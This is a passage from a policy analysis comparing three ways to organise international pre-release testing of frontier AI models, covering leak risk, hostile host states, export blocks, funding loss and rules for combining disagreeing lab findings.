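$$1-(1-0.02)^N.$$

The chance of a leak is then 2 per cent with one site, 5.9 per cent with three and 18 per cent with ten. The 2 per cent figure is invented, and the formula assumes that every site is equally secure and every leak equally bad. The office could reduce the risk by sending each model to only two sites and keeping the weights at one of them or on the developer's premises. The four endorsed institutes in the first design would add less risk because they already receive models for their own governments.

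### The same four problems in each design

| Event | Endorsed institutes | Central laboratory | Office with regional sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host turns hostile | One region loses its centre and the others continue | Testing may stop until the laboratory moves | The other sites take over; losing the office would delay new tests |
| The developer's home state blocks access | Its own institute can still test but may not share | The laboratory gets no new closed models from that state | One order can cut off every foreign site |
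| The largest payer leaves | Little joint money is lost, but an important institute may go too | Staff or tests have to go once the reserve runs out | The members can close one site and keep the other two |
| Two sites disagree on a danger | Governments choose the report they prefer | A mistake may go unnoticed because there is no second site | A third site repeats the disputed test |

If the host country turns hostile, a single laboratory has the most to lose, because its people, machines and secrets are all in that country. Its members own the organisation and could move it elsewhere, as happened with the science centre in Moscow, but building a new computing site might take five years.

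The endorsed institutes would survive this better as a group. But the countries served by the lost centre would have no claim on its staff or equipment, and staff at another centre might not know their languages.

In the third design, the office would cancel the hostile site's access and send its work to the other two. Two sites would be just enough if the members had bought the spare capacity described earlier. A hostile government could do more damage at the office, which holds all the contracts. The office should therefore keep copies of them in another country and name a deputy there who can sign on its behalf. Its fifty staff need only laptops, so the office would also be much easier to move than a laboratory.

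**The developer's home state blocks access.** None of the designs solves this. If A orders its developers not to share a model abroad, A's institute can probably still test it, but that institute belongs to the government that gave the order. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the American institute renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to reflect directives from the commerce secretary. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) adds that, under the institute's May 2026 agreements, developers may provide versions with fewer safeguards. Other countries' evaluators would most like to see those versions, but permission to share them is probably the hardest to get.

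Separate agreements let a favoured ally negotiate its way back in, as the UK did in October, while smaller members wait. With one agreement for all the sites, A could not openly favour B over J and the members would bargain together, but A could also shut them all out with a single letter.

The members' main leverage would be access to their market, as Trager and colleagues propose. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 15 per cent for China and 5 per cent for the EU. A general ban on American AI would therefore hurt companies and hospitals in the members' own countries long before it changed US policy. A threat to stop buying one developer's newest model for government use would be more believable but weaker.

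American opposition could begin before any centre opened. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that the UK needs both the United States and China on board to secure global guardrails. Participants at an event in Ottawa were more confident about going ahead without them. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that they thought middle powers could create an influential new authority over AI companies. The event's rules kept the speakers' names secret, so it is hard to judge how much official support the idea had.

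The US government might object least to the endorsed institutes, because its own institute could be one of them without sharing its secrets. A central laboratory abroad would look more like a rival. Without American cooperation, the endorsed institutes or a central laboratory could still train officials and test open-weight models and products already on sale, but this work would not include the pre-release tests requested in the September call.

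**The largest payer leaves.** The first design would lose only €1.1 million of joint money if A left. The greater loss would be A's institute, which might be one of only four centres and have the best access to models.

The central laboratory would face the €22 million annual gap described earlier, which its reserves could cover for about 27 months. After that it would have to dismiss evaluators or run fewer tests. It could not easily save on its secure building, which costs about the same whether 78 or 100 people work there.

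The office and sites would have the same funding gap, but the members could deal with it more easily by closing one site. With €78 million, they could keep the office and two sites for €72 million and spend the remaining €6 million on language testing or training. They would then have no spare capacity if another host caused trouble. The member whose site closed would be angry and might leave too, so the contracts should set out in advance how the members will choose which site to close.

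**Two sites disagree.** Suppose a laboratory detects a dangerous capability in 80 per cent of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5 per cent of the models that don't. If laboratories make their mistakes independently, the rule for combining their findings greatly affects both error rates.

| Rule for reporting a danger | Real dangers reported (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory decides | 80 | 5 |
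| Either of two laboratories finds it | 96 | 9.8 |
| Both of two laboratories find it | 64 | 0.3 |
| At least two of three find it | 90 | 0.7 |

Requiring two laboratories to both find a danger would miss more than a third of real dangers, so this rule could be the most dangerous option even though it sounds careful. Requiring two out of three laboratories to find it would miss fewer dangers and raise fewer false alarms than relying on a single laboratory. The advantage would be smaller in practice, because laboratories that use the same software or training material are likely to make the same mistakes.

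The endorsed institutes would have a common rule only if their memorandum included one. Each would publish its own report, and A would naturally quote the one that cleared its developer. A central laboratory could set up two teams, but they would probably share tools, colleagues and a director, which would make it difficult for either team to check the other's work independently.

The office could ask the third site to test the model. That site should start by repeating the method that revealed the danger, because this is much quicker than searching for a new one. If the site could not finish before the release date, the office could warn the members' governments in confidence and tell the public that the laboratories disagreed. The developer might still release the model, since none of the three designs gives the testers the power to stop it.
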